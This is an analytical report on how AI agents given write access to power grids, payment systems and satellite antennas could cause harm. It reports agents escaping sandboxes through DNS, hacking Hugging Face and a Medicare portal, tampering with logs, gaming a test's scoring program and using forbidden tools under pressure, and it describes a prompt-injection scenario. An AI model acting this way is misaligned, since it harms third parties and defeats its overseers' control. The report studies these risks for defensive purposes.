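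Judge Vargas dismissed the states' case on 23 September 2026. *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* (Varona, 2026) and *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, give the same two grounds. First, the Treasury's DOGE team had disbanded, so there was no access left to stop. Second, the states had also challenged an automated process the team built to flag payments that might conflict with the administration's policies, but they did not allege that it had cancelled any payment due to them. The dismissal therefore left open whether the original access was lawful.

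Vargas distinguished between flagging a payment for review and withholding it. The technical difference can be small. A flag is only information if the software pays unless someone objects, but if the software waits until someone clears the flag, the flagging tool can block payments, and a busy reviewer can turn a short check into a long delay.

Parts of the dispute are unresolved. In July 2026 a court in Virginia let a separate privacy lawsuit about Treasury and personnel data go ahead, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access to Treasury*. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports another judge's October 2026 ruling that the government's personnel office had broken privacy law by giving DOGE staff broad access to its records. That ruling does not cover the Treasury's payment systems. GAO is preparing a second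 report, on access to those systems after 11 April 2025.

### Tests of AI agents

Researchers have begun testing whether an AI agent could manage a bank's cash during the day. In a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, Aldasoro and Desai gave a version of ChatGPT simulated payment problems (*AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, 2025). The model had to keep enough cash in reserve, decide which payments to make first when money was short, and balance the speed of payments against the amount of cash it used.

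Without special training for the task, the model closely matched the cautious practices of human cash managers. Its recommendations kept enough money in reserve for possible shocks while limiting delays. This suggests that a general-purpose model can give sensible advice about a clearly described situation. Like the tests on simulated grids, the result is weaker evidence of how a model would perform in real work, and at a real bank a fraudster may also be trying to trigger a payment.

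Testing one agent at a time also leaves out how banks affect each other. It can be sensible for a single bank to hold on to cash when an expected payment is late. But if every bank uses the same model and it reacts to the same late payment by waiting, the banks could stop paying one another, as A and B did in the example. A useful next test would put many agents in one simulated system and remove a large payment.

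Aldasoro and Desai's agent only made recommendations in simulations. No public test shows a language-model agent settling payments between banks by itself. Ordinary software settles these payments without a person approving each transfer, because it follows fixed rules about who may pay and whether they have enough money.

An agent could do harm without running the settlement system. If a bank gave it the credentials to send payment instructions and it sent a mistaken one, Fedwire would process the instruction like any other and the transfer would be final. A bank that bought the agent from another company would still be responsible for it under the financial rules on outside technology suppliers. Shopping agents that pay with a customer's card have much more limited access. They can start a payment, but the card companies and banks settle it, and the customer can often dispute the charge.

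## How does an AI system come to issue a harmful command?

An AI agent that holds a bank's credentials can send a mistaken payment even if nobody has hacked it and its software is running normally. AI systems that control power plants or antennas can issue harmful commands under the same conditions. The system may wrongly predict what a command will do, pursue a badly chosen goal, rely on false data or take steps that nobody asked for. Staff at the AI operator can also misuse the system on purpose, which is a separate problem.

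### A valid command with the wrong effect

Control-room software can easily check that a command has the right format and a plausible value, but it is harder to check that the command will do what the sender expects. Suppose a region is 50 MW short of power, and an AI system responds by setting a group of batteries to +50 MW. In the model's training data, a positive number meant discharging, but for these batteries it means charging. They accept the command and draw 50 MW from the grid, which doubles the shortage to 100 MW.

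Agents usually work in a loop, rereading the measurements after each action. Here the loop makes the shortage worse. According to the agent's records, the batteries are supplying 50 MW and the region still needs another 100 MW, so the agent raises the setpoint to 150 MW. The shortage grows to 200 MW, then to 400 MW a round later. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers power grids, points out that errors can accumulate over such loops in a way they don't when a model answers a single question. Some actions are also irreversible, so the next round can't correct them.

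Conventional programs contain sign errors too, but they usually make the same error every time, so a test that covers the case will find it. A language model may get the sign right in a hundred tests and wrong in the next, because its output is partly random and can change with small differences in wording. The trade publication RTO Insider warns that the power industry risks "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism".

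### An objective that leaves something out

Engineers often give an AI system its goal as a quantity to minimise. For a decision about reserves, the quantity might be:

total cost = cost of the reserve + chance of a blackout × energy customers lose × value of that energy

Suppose a reserve costs $2,000 an hour. Without it, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of a blackout in which customers lose 5,000 megawatt-hours. If the engineers value each lost megawatt-hour at $10,000, going without the reserve has an expected cost of $5,000 an hour, so the system buys the reserve. If they enter $1,000 instead, the expected cost falls to $500 an hour and the system doesn't buy it.

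The calculation is correct in both cases, and the command to drop the reserve follows directly from a number a person chose. Without the reserve, a blackout would occur about every 14 months on average.

An AI system pursuing its objective can also treat customers unfairly without causing a blackout. RAND gives the example of a system that diverts energy away from older, less efficient homes to improve the performance of the grid as a whole. A human dispatcher would probably hesitate to do that in winter, but the AI system will take the residents into account only if its objective or limits require it to.

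### Conditions unlike the training data

A machine-learning model is most reliable when conditions resemble those in its training data. Suppose a model has learned from mild winters that electricity demand rises by 300 MW for each degree the temperature drops. But below −15°C, many heat pumps in the region switch on electric backup heaters, and demand rises by 600 MW per degree. At −20°C, the model's forecast is therefore 1,500 MW too low. If a program schedules power plants directly from that forecast, it will run too few of them.

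RAND warns that, for the same reason, AI could make erratic decisions in natural disasters and other emergencies. More data helps only to a degree, because the worst events are rare. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first of its kind in Europe, so a model could not have learned to recognise it from records of earlier European blackouts. Simulations can supply some of the missing data, but only for events that somebody thinks to simulate.

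Safety engineers deal with this by writing down the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, called its *operational design domain*. Al-Refai and colleagues explain that the system then has to detect when it has left those conditions and switch to a safe fallback. It is easy to detect a temperature of −20°C, but much harder to detect an unusual combination of measurements that are each within their limits.

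### False measurements and misleading text

Even a well-trained model will issue harmful commands if its inputs are wrong. A failed sensor may keep sending its last reading, for example, so that a line appears to carry 300 MW long after the flow has risen to 430 MW.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measured how disturbed inputs affect an AI agent that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated grid. Under random disturbances, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did without them. When a program that had learned which disturbances did the most damage chose them instead, all three performance measures fell below 30% of the undisturbed level. An agent that copes well with random sensor faults may therefore do badly against an attacker who chooses which measurements to falsify.

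Language models receive their instructions and their data as one stream of text, so a model can follow a sentence in a maintenance report as if it were an order from the grid operator. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness *prompt injection*.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, gives a hypothetical example of this in a grid company's control room. The company uses an assistant that looks things up in manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources while the grid is under stress, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The person on duty, tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. Other tools may then reuse the false information, which delays the recovery.

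### One error in many places

Suppose ten grid operators use ten unrelated AI systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten instead use the same model and the error comes from that model, the chance is 1%. An error that removes 300 MW of supply is a minor event for a large grid, but ten at once remove 3 GW, which equals the "reference incident", the loss of supply that Europe's reserves must cover.

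Thapa and colleagues note that a compromised model or update can expose otherwise unrelated organisations to the same fault. Engineers call the result a *common-cause failure*. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In 2024 a faulty update from a single cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices around the world, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*.

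Buying from different suppliers reduces this risk but may not remove it, since models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. AI systems on the same grid also affect each other through the grid, even if they share no software.

### RAND's simulation of many AI operators

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, studies this interaction in a simplified model of a grid. The players are power producers, which try to keep their costs low, and companies that buy electricity for groups of customers and benefit from consumption. All of them incur a penalty that grows with the gap between total supply and total demand. The model combines the benefits, costs and penalty into a single score for the whole grid. The best possible score is near zero, and worse scores are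 negative.

At each step, the program picks one player at random to choose a new level of production or consumption. Some players lose their communications at random and have to keep their old level. The others choose by a rule that favours better options but sometimes picks a poor one:

probability of option a = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u) over all options

Here u is the player's payoff from an option, and a higher T makes the player more likely to choose the best option. If two options have payoffs of 0 and −3, a player with T = 1 picks the worse one about 5% of the time. With T = 2, this falls to about 0.25%.

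Tapia and colleagues represented AI as an advantage that some players had over the rest. They tested four advantages separately:

- considering every possible option, while players without AI considered only levels close to their current one
- getting to choose more often
- losing communications half as often
- having a higher T, and so picking the best option more reliably.

For each advantage, they varied the number of players with AI from one of each type to about a dozen and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level.

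Only the ability to consider every option made the grid perform worse. When a few players had this ability, the score rose towards its best value and mostly stayed there. When more players had it, the score rose faster, but more runs then fell towards a much worse state. When the researchers replicated the game on which they based their model, that state scored about −4.5 million, and no run that settled there recovered.

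The cause was rare mistakes. A player limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next player can usually correct, but a player with the full range of options can make one too large for anyone else to offset. Suppose each choice by an AI player has a 0.1% chance of being disastrous. If AI players make 100 of the 1,000 choices, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If they make 500, it is 39%.

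The researchers also limited the AI players to small changes while keeping their other advantages. The score then settled at about −970,000. This was well below the grid's average of roughly −15,000 with very few AI players, but the collapse did not occur.

In its public summary, RAND explains the result differently, saying that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. But in the working paper, the players without AI seem to steady the grid, and the trouble comes from large mistakes they cannot offset. The simulated "AI" also uses no machine learning. It is a longer list of options with a partly random rule for choosing among them, and a human player with the same list and rule would do equally badly. The simulation is therefore evidence about the danger of letting many companies make large changes independently, but only weak evidence about AI itself.

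The model also has no lines that can overload and no spreading failures, which cause real blackouts. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the original game, and their text and graphs are inconsistent about whether the grid did best with three or six AI players of each type. The paper has not had formal peer review, and it presents its findings as suggestions for further research. RAND's phrase about a "critical mass" of AI operators shouldn't be read as a threshold for any actual grid.

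### Actions beyond the assigned task

An AI system can also understand its inputs and its task correctly and still do something that nobody authorised. Suppose an agent has to book an antenna for a satellite by 18:00, and the booking system rejects the request because another customer has the slot. The agent's account also lets it edit the weights that set each customer's priority, because whoever created the account gave it more permissions than the job required. The agent raises its own customer's weight and gets the slot, and the other customer's satellite loses its scheduled contact with the ground.

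*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested how often language models take forbidden shortcuts of this kind. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, meaning an AI system's attempts to copy itself or gain resources. None of them involves infrastructure controls; the cybersecurity scenarios come closest.

In each scenario, the model has a task and two simulated tools for completing it. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other by name and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, with a message making clear that the model is not at fault. The model then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure on it, for instance with a closer deadline, larger financial losses or a threat to replace it. The model fails the scenario if it uses the forbidden tool even once. To pass, it must keep trying the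 safe tool or give up.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool. For the last column, the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
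| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Tests under calm conditions can mislead. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4, but under pressure it used the forbidden tool more than six times as often. A grid operator that tested an agent only on quiet days would learn little about how it behaves during a storm, when alarms are sounding and managers want the power back.

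The models had the relevant information. When the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases. Asking an agent about its rules is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will follow them. More capable models weren't noticeably safer. Scores on a general ranking of language models had almost no correlation with the results.

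OpenAI's o4-mini used a forbidden tool almost four times as often when the tool's name did not sound dangerous. This matters for control rooms, where a function that bypasses a safety limit may have a bland label such as "maintenance mode".

These percentages do not predict how often agents will misbehave in practice. Sehwag and colleagues made the safe tool fail every time and pressured the models for up to 156 turns, whereas in ordinary work the permitted method usually succeeds. They also simulated the tools, which may have affected how some models behaved. All 12 models are older than those involved in the 2026 incidents.

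### The incidents of 2026

Three cases that became public in 2026 provide evidence from outside simulations.

The largest incident was the cyberattack that OpenAI was still explaining when it met the utilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days in July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 took part in the attack.

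Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 19 June local time. The agent reached non-public files but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The third case came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing seven models on a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

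Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of AISI's 19 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to other settings because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the cases belonged to a single line of activity.

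OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Such incidents may therefore be very rare per run, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate a rate.

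### Loss of control, or carelessness?

Some researchers see the incidents as an early loss of control. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators, giving a personal view, calls it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

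Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagrees. He told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". In his view, they communicated because their training rewarded it, and the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) uses the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

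The investigations partly support both sides. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, not pursuing a purpose of their own. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they spent days trying to make the test's scoring program accept cheats. But their efforts included attempts to tamper with logs, which are hard to explain by weak containment alone.

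AISI's findings are similarly mixed. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. But in other runs an agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it. AISI can't tell how far the agents believed the situation was real.

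Nobody has established what part training played in the Hugging Face attack. METR called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Even if Misra is right, his explanation offers infrastructure owners little reassurance. Developers train agents to finish difficult tasks without giving up, and customers pay for that persistence. If ordinary training and careless permissions are enough to produce a break-in, the same combination could occur at a utility. Tighter permissions and better isolation should largely solve the problem if the cause is negligence, but if agents are becoming hard to control, those measures may work only until the agents are capable enough to get around them.

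A grid operator can cancel the credential it issued to an AI agent wherever the model runs, which stops the agent's commands unless it has found another way in. This makes the risk of an agent escaping its developer's control less important here. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Gulf News that an agent might move to computers its developer does not control, so that nobody could switch it off. John Thickstun of Cornell University finds this unrealistic for now, because the best models need huge data centres.

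Some infrastructure specialists think the debate focuses on the wrong risk. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says that energy systems were easy to attack long before AI agents existed. Habertürk's *Enerji sistemlerinin en büyük siber tehlikesi hala insan! Başıboş yapay zeka değil* reports that he worries more about malicious people using generative AI than about agents acting on their own. The attack on Ukraine's power grid supports his view, since people carried it out and had a clear reason to. But his comparison concerns attacks from outside, and a company that gives an AI system write access creates a risk that requires no attacker.

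### From websites to control rooms

Investigators did not report that an agent opened a breaker, moved an antenna or released a payment in any of these three incidents. The targets were a technology company, a statistics portal and people who maintain public software, all reachable over the internet. The agents were unreleased models or test versions without their usual filters. The incidents do not show that an agent could get from the internet into a well-separated control network, or that it would operate the equipment correctly once there.

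In all three cases the agents targeted systems or people outside their assigned task, which shows that the wording of a task is not a reliable limit on what an agent will do. In a control room, an agent whose account has broad permissions could exceed its task without breaking into anything. It could use commands that its account allows, and the software would accept them as routine.

The Medicare agent also briefly gained limited write access. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it created a test file on the server and read it back. This did no known harm, but an agent with a research task had changed the state of a government computer.

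The slow discovery of these incidents is a worse sign for infrastructure. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened, and told the Australian government on 10 September. An OpenAI executive accepted that Australia might otherwise never have found out. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. Both organisations had time to investigate because nothing was failing in the meantime, whereas the final sequence of disconnections in Spain took 24 seconds.

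## How can the company that runs the AI system misuse, lose or withdraw its control?

An AI system can work exactly as its developers intended and still do harm because of the AI operator, the company that holds its credentials. In the wind-farm example, whoever controls the AI operator's account can set the farm to 150 MW or to zero, and the terminal unit will carry out either command. The company's leaders may decide to use this access, an employee may abuse it, or a thief may steal it. A government may order the company to act or to stop. The service may fail, the company may withdraw it, or an update may change the system's behaviour without the grid operator requesting it.

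Most of the evidence comes from products other than AI systems that control infrastructure. Suppliers of satellite links, office software and trains have been accused of switching off products their customers needed, and two AI companies suspended use of their own models in 2026.

### Decisions by the company's leaders

In September 2022 Ukraine's army relied on SpaceX's Starlink for communications as it tried to retake territory around Kherson. Three people told Reuters that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, ordered a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in parts of the area, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Employees then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's account of the Reuters investigation. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022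 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and artillery units lost the connection that helped them aim.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate", and Musk has denied giving such an order, as Babel notes. Outsiders can't verify whether he gave it, because Reuters' account relies on unnamed people and the company holds the records.

In 2023 Musk said he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink near Crimea because he believed Ukraine wanted it for an attack on the Russian fleet. By his own account, the head of a supplier decided where an army had a connection. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 President Zelenskyy was still asking American officials to help him get Musk's permission to use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia.

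A supplier can also program its product in advance to stop working under certain conditions. In 2022, several trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after an independent workshop serviced them. The workshop hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who extracted the program from the trains' control computers. They said it contained hidden instructions to disable a train, for example when it had stood for days at the coordinates of a competing workshop. They also found an undocumented sequence of buttons in the cab that unlocked the train.

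Newag denied ever installing such locks. It called the accusation slander by a competitor, suggested that someone else had tampered with the software, and later sued the researchers and the workshop. If the researchers are right, the locks worked without a connection to Newag, so a railway could not have protected itself by cutting off its remote access.

### Insiders and stolen credentials

An employee of an AI operator can misuse the system without logging in to the grid's control system. A language model follows standing instructions that the AI operator writes, and anyone who can edit them could change them to allow 480 MW on a power line with a 400 MW limit. The model would then send correctly formatted commands from its usual account.

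Something similar happened to the chatbot Grok in May 2025, when Musk's company xAI said that an unauthorised change to its instructions had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours because the answers were public and absurd, but a slightly wrong line limit would be much harder to notice.

Attackers have a strong reason to target an AI operator, because one company may hold the credentials for many customers' systems. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites. They used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of those businesses' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The attackers who switched off Ukrainian substations in 2015 had to break into three electricity companies separately, but someone who took over an AI operator's systems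 could send commands to every grid it serves.

The thief could also be one of the AI company's own agents. In October 2026, OpenAI described the results of having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found services that OpenAI had set up wrongly and unknown flaws in open-source software. They used these weaknesses to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

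OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses its agents found, and that none offered an easy route to the internet that also evaded its monitoring. The tests did not involve any utility's credentials. But if an AI company stored such credentials on a network its agents could reach, an escaped agent might be able to use them.

### Orders from governments

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order also covered its foreign employees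 and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Customers lost service in this case. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) explains that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and requests from other companies' software stopped working, although new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to another model. The company's older models were unaffected. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

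Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. This account comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute and had a commercial interest in it, though it complied with the order at once.

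The damage was probably small because Fable 5 was only three days old, and few customers could have come to depend on it. A grid operator that had used a model for two years would be worse off. The supplier's engineers who knew its installation best might also be foreign nationals, who would have lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), sees an escalation in the American use of export controls that affects AI companies' customers as well as the companies.

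Sanctions imposed outside a supplier's home country can also lead it to cut off a customer. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian company whose majority owners are Russian and which runs India's second-largest single-site refinery. Microsoft, an American company that also does business in Europe, then suspended Nayara's services. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products with "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara also said Microsoft had acted only on its own interpretation of the sanctions, and that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension.

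Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, confirmed this publicly and said it was discussing continued service with the European Union (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025). The court never ruled on whether the suspension was lawful, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Nayara, however, says the court disposed of the petition in its favour, as reported in WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025).

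The suspension affected Nayara's office systems, such as Outlook and Teams, and the company moved its communications to Rediff, an Indian provider, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara had told the court that employees could not reach emails and data they needed for daily work, but after the services were restored it said there had been no disruption to business continuity. The case is good evidence that a supplier can cut off an energy company at short notice, but weak evidence that doing so stops the flow of energy. An AI system adapted to one company's network, equipment names and procedures would take much longer to replace than an email service, which takes days.

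In both cases, the order led a supplier to stop a service. A government could also order an AI operator to send commands or hand over its keys, and might forbid the operator from telling the infrastructure owner.

### Withdrawal for good reasons

A company may also stop an AI system it no longer trusts. OpenAI did so in September 2026, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool kept returning irrelevant results, it tried other search engines, but the block stopped it. It then discovered that the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, could still reach the public internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

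An OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It first asked for the capital of France as a test, and when the right answer came back, it sent 18 more questions. OpenAI's controls should have stopped the run automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If an agent were sending commands to a power grid, that delay would matter more than the later pause in training.

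OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *Inference* means running a trained model, and *tool use* means letting it act through other software, which is how an AI system would use write access. If OpenAI's wording is taken literally, the pause could have shut down customers' agents.

The pause probably didn't interrupt service to customers. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and a line of agents that work continuously on their users' behalf, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October. About three weeks later, it said that it had resumed training and "internal inference", as quoted by The Tribune. That phrase suggests the restriction applied to the company's own use. Neither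 outlet mentions customers losing service, but OpenAI did hold back a more advanced model that it had been about to release.

OpenAI halted work on its models twice in three months and expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company has promised to slow or stop the deployment of systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard.

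Such a promise is sensible for an AI company, but it could seriously harm a grid operator that relies on the system. The more useful the system's write access is, the harder it becomes for people to take over when the supplier withdraws. Suppose an AI system sends 600 setpoint changes during a four-hour evening peak. A dispatcher who works out each change by hand in four minutes can make 60 in that time, so the grid operator would need ten dispatchers to replace the system.

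The developer and the grid operator may also want different amounts of notice before the developer stops the model. With two hours' warning, the grid operator could call in staff and lower the flows on its busiest lines, but a model that its own developer distrusts would remain in control during that time. An immediate stop would avoid this but leave the dispatchers unprepared. Giving notice would be reasonable if the model sometimes wastes money, but not if it has begun to get around its restrictions.

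Ordinary outages have the same effect without anyone making a decision. A supplier that guarantees 99.9% availability may be offline for almost nine hours a year, and a storm that damages power lines can also cut the data link to the supplier. An outage can also interrupt the AI system partway through a task. If the service fails after the system has cut a wind farm's output by 50 MW to relieve an overloaded line, but before it has raised a gas plant's output to match, the grid is left 50 MW short.

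### Updates that change behaviour

When Fable 5 returned in July, it came with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon's researchers found, but that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, Fable 5 users receive a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

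This is a reasonable tradeoff for the general public. For an infrastructure owner, it could mean that a model the owner has tested is replaced in the middle of a task by one it hasn't. Requests may also be blocked during an emergency, when the owner most needs answers. An engineer repairing control-room software during a cyberattack has to ask about the attack, and those questions look more suspicious than routine ones. If an update raised the share of wrongly blocked requests from 0.1% to 0.5%, an owner sending 2,000 requests a day would have ten wrongly blocked instead of two, and most of the ten might fall within the same hour.

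Updates to an AI model are harder to check than updates to conventional software. A conventional supplier can list which functions it changed, and engineers can concentrate their tests on those. Retraining a language model can shift its behaviour slightly in any situation, including ones unrelated to the update's purpose. If a new version makes a dangerous mistake in one in every 1,000 situations, a grid operator that tests 500 randomly chosen situations has a 61% chance of missing it.

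The owner may not learn that the model has been updated. If the model runs in the AI operator's data centre, the same account keeps sending commands in the same format, and the grid operator's log doesn't show that they now come from a different model.

### Conflicts of interest

An AI operator can also profit from the decisions its system makes for an infrastructure owner. Electricity is the clearest case, because AI companies need so much of it. OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia would draw 3.2 GW. Large technology companies also trade power. In 2010 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authorised a Google subsidiary, Google Energy, to sell electricity wholesale at market rates. Google said it mainly wanted more freedom to buy renewable power for its data centres. The commission gave an Apple subsidiary the same permission in 2016.

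In many American electricity markets, the wholesale price rises in places where full transmission lines keep cheaper power out. How a grid operator relieves an overload therefore affects who pays more.

Suppose an AI system can relieve an overload in two ways that are equally safe and cost the grid the same. The first keeps the electricity price near a 1,000 MW data centre at $30 per megawatt-hour, and the second raises it to $34. If the company that runs the AI owns the data centre and buys its power at that price, the first option saves it $4,000 an hour, or $8 million over 2,000 such hours a year. Tests for errors would not catch a bias towards the first option, because every command would be correct. A regulator would have to compare thousands of decisions and show that the AI favoured the data centre too often when the options were otherwise equal.

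A model can become biased in the company's favor without anyone intending it. Engineers may try several versions and keep the one with the best results, and if those results include the company's power bill, they will tend to select a biased version. Google's and Apple's permissions show only that technology companies can hold both roles. Neither company is known to run an AI system that controls a public grid.

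The same problem could arise in emergencies. OpenAI has agreed to free up as much as 1 GW in Georgia when the grid is under strain. If the local utility also bought an AI system from OpenAI to judge how severe the strain was, OpenAI's software would help determine when OpenAI had to cut its own consumption. No such arrangement is known to exist.

Satellite owners could face a similar problem. Amazon rents antenna time to them and is also building its own satellite internet network. If a company in that position let an AI system set the priorities for shared antennas, some of its customers would be competing with it for antenna time.

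### What is new compared with ordinary software?

Infrastructure owners already depend on suppliers with remote access. A turbine manufacturer may be able to stop its machines from another country, and a cloud company can suspend a customer's account. All six routes exist without AI, but several become easier to use or harder to detect when the supplier's AI system also chooses the actions.

| Route | Conventional software | An AI system that chooses the actions |
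|---|---|---|
| Decision by leaders | They can switch off a service or hide a lock in a program | They can also tilt thousands of ordinary decisions slightly |
| Insider | Has to alter a program or misuse an account | May only have to edit a written instruction |
| Stolen credentials | The thief has to learn how the equipment works | The thief can ask the AI system to work out the commands |
| Government order | A tool stops working, or the supplier sends a command | The order can also change how the system makes its choices |
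| Outage or withdrawal | Fixed rules on the owner's own computers may keep running | The owner has to replace the judgement as well as the tool |
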